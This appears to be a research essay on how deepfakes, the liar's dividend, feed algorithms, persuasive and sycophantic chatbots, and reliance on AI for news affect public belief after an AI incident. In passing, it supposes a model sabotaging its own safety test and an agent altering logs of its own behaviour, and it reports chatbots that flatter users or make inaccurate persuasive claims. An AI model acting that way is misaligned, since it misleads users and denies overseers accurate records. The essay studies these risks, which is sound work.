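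AI can now supply that kind of evidence, but the facts may still be easy to check. In January 2025, as fires burned around Los Angeles, AI-made images of the Hollywood sign in flames spread online. Reporters soon established that the sign was untouched. Facts are harder to check in a war, because few outsiders can go and look. During the 2026 Iran war, AI-made videos were so common that people wrongly identified real ones as AI, according to the Wikipedia article *Liar's dividend*, which cites The New York Times.

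For AI incidents, this suggests that false details about real events are more dangerous than invented events. Residents can disprove a story that an AI has cut off their town's water by turning on a tap, but if the water really is off, that check can't tell them whether foreign hackers did it. Such a claim is especially hard to correct when part of it is true. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, gives the example of Metro Bank, a British bank whose customers withdrew money in 2019 after false rumours about its stability spread on WhatsApp. The bank was solvent, but its share price had been falling.

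### The liar's dividend

Most of the harms that the law professors Chesney and Citron described come from people believing a deepfake, but one comes from people denying real evidence. A person caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake, and listeners who know that deepfakes exist may believe him. Chesney and Citron named this advantage the *liar's dividend*. They pointed out that it grows as the public learns about deepfakes, so teaching people about fakes also helps liars.

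*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on whether the dividend exists. Its five surveys ran between February 2021 and November 2022 and covered 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four still held office or was running for it. Some participants watched a video of the remarks, while others read a text account based on a transcript.

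In four of the five surveys, some participants then saw no reply from the politician, while others read one, written by the researchers, that falsely called the story misinformation. One version of the reply stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

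Two of the surveys, conducted almost two years apart, used both text and video. This table shows how much support rose compared with silence, in standard deviations. Political psychologists regard 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Evidence | Survey | Reply stressing uncertainty | Reply blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text | November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
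| Video | February 2021 | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| Video | November 2022 | no significant gain | 0.14 |

In the first survey, 44% of people who read about the scandal opposed a politician who stayed silent, while 32% to 34% opposed one who falsely called the story misinformation. Blaming the other side raised support among people in both parties, by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and 0.17 in the opposing party.

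It is less clear that the lie worked by making people disbelieve the story. In three of the surveys, the lie had no significant effect on belief. Schiff and colleagues suspected that their question was ambiguous, so in the last survey they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. With no reply, 44% thought so, compared with 36% after the reply stressing uncertainty and 35% after the reply blaming opponents.

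It is also unclear whether the dividend owes much to AI. A separate survey of 2,996 people compared the misinformation claim that stressed uncertainty with an apology and with a simple denial that did not mention misinformation. The misinformation claim won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but its lead over the simple denial was small enough to be due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before anyone could fake a video, and simple denials may work about as well as claims of misinformation.

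The reassuring results for video may not last. Between the two surveys, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and in the second survey one of the two replies worked against video. Greater awareness of deepfakes is only one possible explanation, because the second survey also came just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was strong. The researchers suggested in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* that such denials might become more effective as awareness grows.

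A newer experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), did find a dividend for video. The researchers showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine clips of two American state politicians slurring their words in speeches, and told them that the politician was allegedly drunk. Half then read a statement calling the clip a deepfake, and half read an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologized. People who read the lie were also more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video.

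This evidence is weaker than it looks. An apology for being drunk at work confirms that the politician was drunk at work, so the comparison may mainly show that confessing hurts a politician. The researchers' own analysis supports this reading, since the belief that the clip was fake accounted for only 0.20 of the total 1.22-point difference. The experiment also had no group that saw no reply, so it cannot show how much a liar gains over someone who says nothing. Schiff and colleagues mostly found no gain for video in that comparison.

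### How well people and software spot fakes

The liar's dividend is larger because people cannot easily tell real recordings from fakes. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes. Average accuracy was about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. People did best with audio, at 62%, and worst with text, at 52%. Most of these studies used fakes made by software that is now several years old.

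Detection software does better in the laboratory than outside it. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test built from fakes that people posted online in 2024, found that the scores of leading open-source detectors fell by 45% to 50% compared with earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic experts. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) gives some of the reasons. Compressing or re-encoding a file, which happens routinely when people share it, can hide the traces that detectors look for. A forger can also remove a watermark or use a tool that never adds one. Ferrara thinks institutions will need a reliable record of where a file came from. A later section covers standards for keeping such records.

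Even a good detector of synthetic media can mislead people when fakes are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips, and that 100 of the 10,000 clips from some event are fake. It will flag 95 fakes and 495 real clips, so about 84% of the clips it flags will be real. Anyone who wants to deny what happened can then cite the detector's results as evidence that real clips are fake.

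Warning people about fakes has a similar drawback. In 2022 John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported two experiments in which they warned people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not help people pick out the manipulated videos, and they made people more likely to think real ones were fake. Grohmann and colleagues cite two further studies in which awareness of misinformation made accurate information seem less credible.

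These warnings made people more sceptical without making them any better at telling true from false. In signal detection terms, the warnings shifted the criterion but did not change sensitivity (d′).

Doubting a fake does not fully protect people from it. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, participants rated a deepfake of a politician low in credibility, yet it still left them with a false belief and a worse opinion of him. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which faked videos hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who realized they were fake. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, but even damage that brief could affect the response to an emergency.

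### Credulity and cynicism

Ferrara describes two ways a society can fail when synthetic content is everywhere and checking it takes substantial resources: *credulity*, in which people believe convincing fabrications, and *cynicism*, in which they believe nothing, including true evidence. A credulous public would produce false alarms about AI, and might also accept a forged video that blames a real AI incident on someone else. A cynical public would miss warnings and be easier to govern badly, since officials and companies would have little reason to fear true evidence against them.

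Cynicism about video evidence can be rational. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, you think there is a 10% chance that an AI has caused an accident at a chemical plant. If it had, the chance of seeing a video of it might be 90%. When fakes are hard to make, the chance of seeing such a video if no accident happened might be 1%. By Bayes' rule, you multiply the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 90, the ratio of the two chances, so the video raises your confidence to 91%. If fakes become easy to make and the 1% rises to 30%, the ratio drops to 3 and the same video should leave you only 25% sure.

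You would then be right to doubt the video, even if it were genuine. This is the paradox in Ferrara's title: people may have good reason to discount digital evidence altogether, and establishing the truth then takes everyone more work. But more sources can restore your confidence. Three independent ones, each as weak as that video, would raise it to 75%. Three accounts reposting one clip would count as only one source. Police, hospitals and newspapers are valuable in a crisis largely because they add independent sources.

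Ferrara's paper is an argument and does not measure whether societies are becoming more cynical. Experiments on the liar's dividend looked for one sign of growing cynicism, lower trust in the media, and mostly did not find it. Schiff and colleagues expected a politician's false claim of misinformation to lower people's general trust in the media, but it had no significant effect compared with silence in any of the four surveys that tested this. Grohmann and colleagues found no effect either. Neither experiment can rule out a slower decline, because participants were exposed to only one or two such lies rather than years of them. Trust also had little room to fall in the American surveys, where only 23% to 33% of people who had seen no such lie said they trusted the media.

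### What would have to be forged or denied

Nearly all of this research concerns politicians and what they did on camera, but video will seldom be the main evidence of an AI incident. An AI agent leaves records of the instructions it received, the commands it ran and the text it wrote while planning. The public usually sees only a few quoted lines from these records, or a company's summary of them.

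| Evidence | What a forger would need | What a denier could say | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of a conversation | A web browser and a few minutes | Someone edited it | The developer, if it kept the conversation |
| Full logs of an agent's actions | Access to the systems that store them | They are incomplete or altered | The developer, its customer and investigators with access |
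| Company statement | A copied web page or a cloned voice | The company has its own motives | Anyone can confirm that the company issued it, but few can check its contents |
| Stopped pumps or lost data | Real sabotage | A person did it | Those affected can confirm the damage, and engineers may find the cause |

Forging an entire serious incident would be hard. In the case of the town's water, the AI developer, the water company and whoever runs the computers in between would all hold records, and their times and commands would have to match. A hacker might change one set but would have trouble changing all three. Tampering is a greater danger when only one set exists. In a laboratory test, the developer may hold the only copy, and an AI agent with access to it could alter the record of its own behaviour.

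Outsiders can sometimes check a transcript by giving the same model the same prompt, but a failure to reproduce an answer does not show that someone made it up. Models often answer differently each time, and developers update or withdraw them.

Denying real evidence looks easier than forging fake evidence. In experiments, the liar's dividend was reliable for text, which is some reason to worry because logs and transcripts are text. If an employee leaked a genuine log in which a model sabotages its own safety test, the company could reply that the log is AI-generated. A language model could easily have written such a log, reporters could not inspect the original, and the employee might have no way to prove where it came from without breaking the law. No experiment has tested a case like this. Readers might trust an AI company less than a politician, or they might find the log too technical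 to judge and let the denial stand.

The liar's dividend is much less useful when the developer itself reports the incident. A company that admits its model broke into someone else's computers has little reason to invent the story, though critics can still call the admission marketing, as some did in 2026. People then argue about what the records mean rather than whether they are genuine. This happened in 2022, when Blake Lemoine published a conversation with Google's LaMDA that he had assembled from several sessions, editing some of his own questions. Google disputed his conclusion that the model was sentient, and the public argument was about that conclusion.

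Synthetic media usually undermines attribution more than it undermines the basic belief that something happened. Outsiders already depended on developers for access to records, and deepfakes increase that dependence because a leaked document is no longer strong evidence on its own.

### The case that the fear is overstated

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are exaggerated. They address three fears: that AI will make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing, and tailored to each reader. On the first, they answer that false stories were already plentiful and that demand limits their effect, since most people read few of them and a small, committed minority reads most. On the second, they argue that misinformation never needed to be realistic, since an old photograph with a new caption is often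 enough to mislead people. On the third, they argue that there was little evidence that tailored messages persuade much better, and that a tailored message still has to reach its target. Their paper predates most experiments on persuasion by chatbots, which raise a separate question.

Simon said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* that they wanted to add some healthy scepticism to a debate about regulation, not to dismiss every concern.

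The 2024 elections tested their argument. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the large effects many had predicted did not appear, and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. Meta similarly reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year. The Southport case is also consistent with this conclusion, since inventing a false name did not require AI.

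Some of the later evidence also supports them. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people false evidence of a scandal involving an innocent politician. Fake videos substantially damaged his reputation and text-only fakes did not, but it made no difference whether the videos were made with AI or ordinary editing. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. Another experiment in the American research on the liar's dividend also found that a fact-check could eliminate the liar's gain. Yang and colleagues do not list fake media as a separate mechanism among the main ways AI could damage collective epistemics.

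The evidence against them is thinner. Dan's result shows that a single AI fake is no more harmful than a single fake made another way, but AI makes fakes far cheaper to produce, so there could be more than fact-checkers can handle. The confusion over real videos in the Iran war suggests that the volume of fakes can matter when events move fast, though nobody has measured how many people were misled or for how long. The experiment in Germany suggests that people may be trusting video somewhat less, though there are doubts about the experiment's design.

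A larger gap is that the argument mostly concerns persuasion. Simon and Altay asked whether AI changed how people voted, but many fakes could make people slower to believe true reports without changing any votes. Elections are also unusually well protected against false claims, because voters have months to decide, they know the candidates, and each campaign has staff to expose the other's lies. After an AI incident, officials may have only a few days to act, relying on the word of a dozen engineers who mostly work for the company that caused it.

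## Political polarization and who believes a warning

Whether people believe the engineers will depend partly on their politics. Suppose everyone accepts that the town's pumps stopped, but supporters of one party believe the investigators, who blame the AI agent, while supporters of the other believe the AI company, which blames a careless employee. *Belief polarization* is growing disagreement between groups about what is true, such as why the pumps stopped. *Affective polarization* is growing dislike and distrust between political groups, whatever their members believe about the facts.

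Belief polarization and affective polarization can each occur without the other. Two parties can agree that an AI stopped the pumps and still fail to pass a law because neither wants the other to have a success. Two parties on good terms can read the same report and disagree about the cause. Belief polarization mostly hinders accepting a report, attributing the incident and agreeing on its meaning, while affective polarization mostly hinders acting together afterwards. But dislike also increases disagreement, since people seldom trust a source they associate with a party they strongly dislike.

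### How a report divides people

Most people who hear of an AI incident will never read the investigation. They will hear what politicians they trust think of it, and many will adopt that view. Political scientists call this following an *elite cue*. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported experiments in which American students judged a welfare policy. When the students were not told which party supported it, liberals preferred a generous policy and conservatives a strict one. When they were told, they mostly followed their own party, even when the policy went against their usual views, and they believed they had judged it on its merits.

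Party leaders' cues probably matter most where people have no settled opinion, as with a new kind of AI incident. An offhand remark by one leader on the first evening could shape what millions of people think of it. These cues are also one explanation for the partisan gaps in behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic. But they can unite a country if the leaders of both parties give the same account.

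People may also resist evidence that threatens a group they belong to, which the law professor Dan Kahan calls *identity-protective* reasoning. He and his colleagues gave Americans a table of figures and asked what it showed. They told some people that the figures came from a test of a skin cream, and others that they came from cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, their skill helped them mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan argues that this makes sense for the individual, because one person's opinion of gun control has almost no effect on gun laws, but he can lose friends if they disagree with it. Similarly, an engineer whose friends all work at AI companies may gain little from concluding that the companies' products are dangerous.

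Later replications have not consistently found that skill with numbers makes people more biased. People can also disagree about the same evidence without any wish to protect their group, which could explain part of the result. Someone who already doubts that handgun bans work has an ordinary reason to double-check a table suggesting that they do, just as anyone would double-check a bank statement that showed an extra million dollars.

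### How careful reasoners can move apart

Unequal trust in the source is enough. Suppose two groups each think there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI agent is dangerous. A research institute investigates and raises the alarm. A reliable institute would do so with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. The first group is certain that the institute is reliable, so by Bayes' rule its belief in the danger becomes

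(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

The second group gives the institute only a 30% chance of being reliable. Otherwise, it expects the institute to raise the alarm with probability 0.8 whether or not there is a danger, perhaps because alarms bring in donations. For this group, the chance of an alarm without any danger is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59, so its belief becomes

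(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.59) = 0.08 / 0.611 ≈ 13%

A third group also gives the institute a 30% chance of being reliable, but thinks it is otherwise a front for AI companies. The group believes these companies make harmless products sound dangerous to market them as powerful, and keep quiet about real dangers because they fear regulation. If the institute is a front, the group expects an alarm with probability 0.9 when there is no danger and only 0.4 when there is. An alarm is then more likely without a danger than with one, so hearing it should make the group *less* worried.

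The table shows what each group believes after one alarm, and after a second from a separate investigation by the same institute.

| Group | Chance of a first alarm if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Belief after one alarm | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure the institute is reliable | 80% | 10% | 47% | 88% |
| Suspects it always raises alarms | 80% | 59% | 13% | 14% |
| Suspects marketing | 52% | 66% | 8% | 6% |

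All three groups start from the same belief and apply the same rule to the same alarms, and none of them reasons badly. They differ only in their opinions of the institute, which each may hold for honest reasons.

Repeating the warning widens the gap between the first two groups from 34 points to 74. The second group will never get above 14%, however many alarms the institute raises, because the alarms also lower its trust in the institute. It expects an unreliable source to raise alarms often, so the first alarm lowers that trust from 30% to 8%.

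A different messenger could be more persuasive. Suppose a company with a long record of playing down risks issues the warning, and the second group thinks it would do so with probability 0.2 if the danger were real and 0.01 if it were not. The warning would raise the probability that group assigns to the danger from 10% to 69%, because the company seems to be speaking against its own interest. The third group would be harder to convince, since it thinks a company gains from calling its own product dangerous.

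### Whether feeds push people apart

Unequal trust can divide people even without AI, but the argument about missed warnings holds only if AI makes such divisions worse. The longest-running test of whether it does is the AI that ranks social media posts.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election. They showed consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. After three months, their polarization on issues, feelings about the other party and political knowledge had not changed significantly.

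Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the echo chamber idea more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months, they reduced the share of posts that users saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 53.7% to 36.2%. The 23,377 participants showed no measurable change on eight sets of attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations.

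One reason may be that Facebook feeds contained less politics than people imagine. Political content made up about 7% of what the median user saw, and only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side. Participants also became more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts that remained.

Meta could not block publication of the results, but it could change its algorithm during the experiments. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period.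 This is a serious objection to the finding that the algorithm protected users from untrustworthy content, but a weaker one to the findings on attitudes, because nobody has shown that the usual ranking would have polarized the participants.

A more basic problem is that both experiments changed the feeds of people who had already used these platforms, often for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) worked around this by studying the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. They could do this because about a quarter of the American X users they recruited in 2023 had chosen a chronological feed. They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

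Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, users became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching it off had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had introduced people to conservative activists, whom they followed and kept following after it was switched off. If so, the Meta results may show only that the effects of an algorithm are hard to undo. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

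People can shift in one direction without becoming more polarized. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats barely moved, which would widen the gap between Democrats and the other two groups. The sample was too small to be sure. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization.

The change in sources may matter more for AI warnings. News organizations wrote 27% of the posts people saw in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic feed, while political activists' share was 21% in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one. Someone using the algorithmic feed would be more likely to learn of an AI incident from an activist than from a reporter, and so to get an interpretation with the news or before it.

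Feeds can affect hostility too. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that rearranged users' X feeds without the company's help. A language model picked out posts that combined several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as contempt for the other party and support for political violence. For a week in summer 2024, the extension moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

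Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing 91% fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer, and seeing 23% more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the American trend in partisan animosity, but that trend is slow and the changes are small. The true warming could plausibly have been as little as 0.15 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so we don't know whether the effect lasted. Still, the experiment shows that AI can help reduce the hostility in a feed as well as increase it.

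### Chatbots that argue

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among posts, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model trying to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, moved opinion by 11.8 percentage points compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

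These effects are large for political persuasion. Giving the models personal information about participants added only about 0.4 points, which supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's earlier scepticism about tailored messages. Offering plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, ahead of appealing to people's moral values or telling personal stories.

Many of the facts were wrong. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use information in its arguments, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors do not seem to add to the persuasion, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. However, that test was weak because the instruction to make things up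 raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

A chatbot that persuades everyone of the same thing would bring people's views closer together. People who initially opposed the chatbot's position moved the most, though they also had the most room to move. Views would move further apart if each side talked to a chatbot that argued for that side's position, which need not be expensive to set up. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of a dozen or more possible replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. An AI company could use the same method to play down an incident, or a campaign group could use it to exaggerate one.

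Outside an experiment, few people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about politics. Opinions of well-known politicians also seem harder to change than opinions on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. People may be easier to persuade about a type of AI failure they have only just heard of, because they seldom have firm opinions about it.

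### Chatbots that agree

Many people may prefer a chatbot that takes their side. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

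Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and left them too sure of themselves. The three experiments included 3,285 people and covered four political topics. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers concluded that people prefer sycophantic AI and don't notice that it is sycophantic, which could create AI echo chambers. Users may therefore avoid the chatbots that would challenge them most.

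Greater confidence can do harm when people are not also more often right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studied 557 people who were trying to discover a hidden rule. An ordinary chatbot, with no instruction to be agreeable, made people more confident but brought them no closer to the answer.

A chatbot that agrees with everyone could divide people after an incident. Suppose one neighbour is 60% sure that an AI stopped the town's pumps, and another is 60% sure that a person did. Each asks the chatbot about it, believing that it is twice as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. If each counts five agreements as five separate pieces of evidence, then by Bayes' rule both become 98% sure of their opposing views, even though the agreements are not evidence for either. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical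 model from a team led by Kartik Chandra at MIT, in which a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into delusion.

The neighbours' chatbot conversations are also private, so other people can't see and correct false claims in them as they can on a public feed. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that these exchanges harden existing beliefs, and that developers add to the problem by training models to satisfy users. They also warn of the opposite problem, in which people who rely on similar models come to express similar ideas. Yang and colleagues think that feedback between people and AI is already making ideas more uniform, and say only that fragmentation may follow. If a few models answered most people's questions about an incident in the same way, they could narrow the gap between parties, for better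 or worse.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The most encouraging evidence comes from people who believe conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI greatly reduced such beliefs, and that the effect persisted two months later. They repeated the experiment in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), varying the conversation to find out why it works. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, with an average of about 81. The AI then replied to their particular reasons.

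| Experiment | What the AI did | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First (1,290 people) | Argued against the theory | 10.9 |
| | Did so after participants learned it would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| | Did so in what participants were told was a debate | 11.9 |
| | Aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| | Kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| | Tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
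| Second (903 people) | Argued against the theory | 14.6 |
| | Sent a single tailored message | 11.8 |
| | Discussed an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiments could have missed smaller differences between the other versions. In the second experiment, 23% of participants who started on the "true" side of the scale finished on the "false" side after a full conversation, compared with 1.5% of those who discussed something else.

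This fits poorly with a strong version of identity-protective reasoning, in which believers reject whatever threatens their group. Even people whose friends and family mostly shared the belief changed their minds by about 7 points more than similar people who discussed an unrelated topic. People who trusted AI more shifted further, but those with little trust in it still shifted by about 11 points. Costello and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

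The effect is large, but most people still believe afterward. A typical participant in the second experiment went from about 81% sure to 66%. The sample may also be missing the most committed believers, since participants had signed up to take online surveys.

An argument can persuade people when a bare warning doesn't, because they can judge some arguments for themselves. In one conversation, the AI explained that the flag on the Moon had a rod along its top edge to hold it out. Anyone can check that against the photographs, whatever they think of chatbots. The second group in the Bayesian example heard only that the institute was alarmed, so they could judge the warning only by the institute's reputation.

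After an AI incident, a chatbot may have few arguments of this kind to offer. Evidence about the Moon landings has accumulated for half a century, and language models have been trained on a great deal of it. In the first days after the pumps stopped, a chatbot would have little to draw on beyond a company statement and some rumours. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because their chatbots also persuaded people by making many factual claims, and many of those claims were wrong.

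### Effects that short experiments can miss

None of these experiments lasted longer than about three months, and most of the conversations with chatbots lasted only minutes. A small daily influence could add up over ten years, or people could get used to it. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not capture the effects of earlier or long-term Facebook use. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization, which suggests that using Facebook can have effects that changing the ranking does not remove.

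Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach everyone. If hostile posts spread further, politicians may write more of them and newspapers may copy their tone. That would affect both the people whose feeds the researchers changed and the people whose feeds they left alone, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

Small average effects can still decide close votes. If support for an emergency law on AI followed a bell curve and stood at 50%, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the effect on X, would reduce it to about 45%. If support stood at 80%, the same shift would reduce it only to about 76%. An effect of this size from feeds could be enough to defeat a law that already divided the public, but could not turn broad agreement into deadlock in a few weeks.

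These experiments also mostly concern familiar subjects, such as immigration, Donald Trump and the Moon landings. None has tracked what people believe in the days after an unfamiliar AI accident, while party leaders are making their first statements and people are each asking a chatbot what happened.

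## Dependence on AI systems for knowing what happened

A resident who asks a chatbot why the town's pumps stopped is relying on it for something she cannot check herself. This is *epistemic dependence*, and it is much older than AI. Hardly anyone, for example, has tested their tap water for lead. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, drawing on the philosopher John Hardwig, points out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone relies on experts and journalists. The arrangement works when those people are honest and know the limits of their knowledge. Having many of them also helps, because someone who doubts one can ask another.

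A search engine preserves some of that variety by returning a list of documents, so the resident can see that the local paper and the water company disagree. A chatbot merges the documents into one fluent answer. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that this makes judging the sources optional, so people feel they know something without having weighed the evidence. Many chatbots link to their sources, but the resident has to click the links to discover the disagreement.

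A country may have hundreds of newspapers, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) puts the number of major AI models at about three to five. The models' answers are also hard to audit. A reader can ask a newspaper editor why they believed the company rather than its engineer, but nobody can reliably say why a model gave one source more weight than another. The model's own explanation may sound plausible without describing how it reached the answer.

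### How many people ask chatbots about the news

The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, bases its yearly report on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. One chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 17% in the youngest group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Press Gazette reports that chatbot use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States.

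So few people get news from chatbots that chatbots could hardly be the main reason for a missed warning today. Of those who do, about 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask the chatbot whether a source is reliable. Asking about reliability is especially common in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey. Among users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

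Few of these people seem to have stopped checking altogether. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of all respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, which is between four and five in ten chatbot news users. Those who clicked were more likely than people coming from search or social media to say they wanted to verify the news.

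### Errors about breaking events

In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union, which ran the study with the BBC, published the results as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. About 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, and 31% had serious sourcing problems. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were each below 25%, according to the EBU and BBC. In some cases, an assistant attributed a false claim to a real news organization. This could be especially harmful after an incident, because a resident who reads that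 the BBC has blamed hackers will trust the claim as much as she trusts the BBC.

The assistants had been improving. ASIS International reports that an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news, compared with 37% in the later study. Models have changed a great deal since the summer of 2025, so 45% is not a reliable estimate of today's error rate. The graders also worked for organizations that compete with chatbots for readers. For a resident deciding where to look, the useful comparison is between the assistants and the neighbours' posts she would otherwise read.

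Breaking events are harder for an AI model to assess than ordinary news because its training data ends months before people use it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave AI models real news stories to discuss. Two of Anthropic's Claude models treated the story as a possible test in at least 23 answers about stories that broke after their training data ended. One answer suggested the test was whether the model would "credulously accept fabricated documents that cast Anthropic negatively".

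That has the same effect as the liar's dividend, even though no one is lying. A model trained only on data from before an AI accident would be especially likely to label it implausible if it was the first of its kind. A chatbot that searches the web can avoid this error if it finds first-hand reports, but these are scarce in the first hours after an accident.

### When several chatbots make the same mistake

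A careful resident might ask chatbots from three companies what caused an incident, and she would probably take their agreement as confirmation. If each chatbot gets the cause wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together less than 1% of the time. But if a misleading early report fools all three in 15% of incidents, they will be wrong together about 15% of the time, even if each chatbot's error rate is still 20%.

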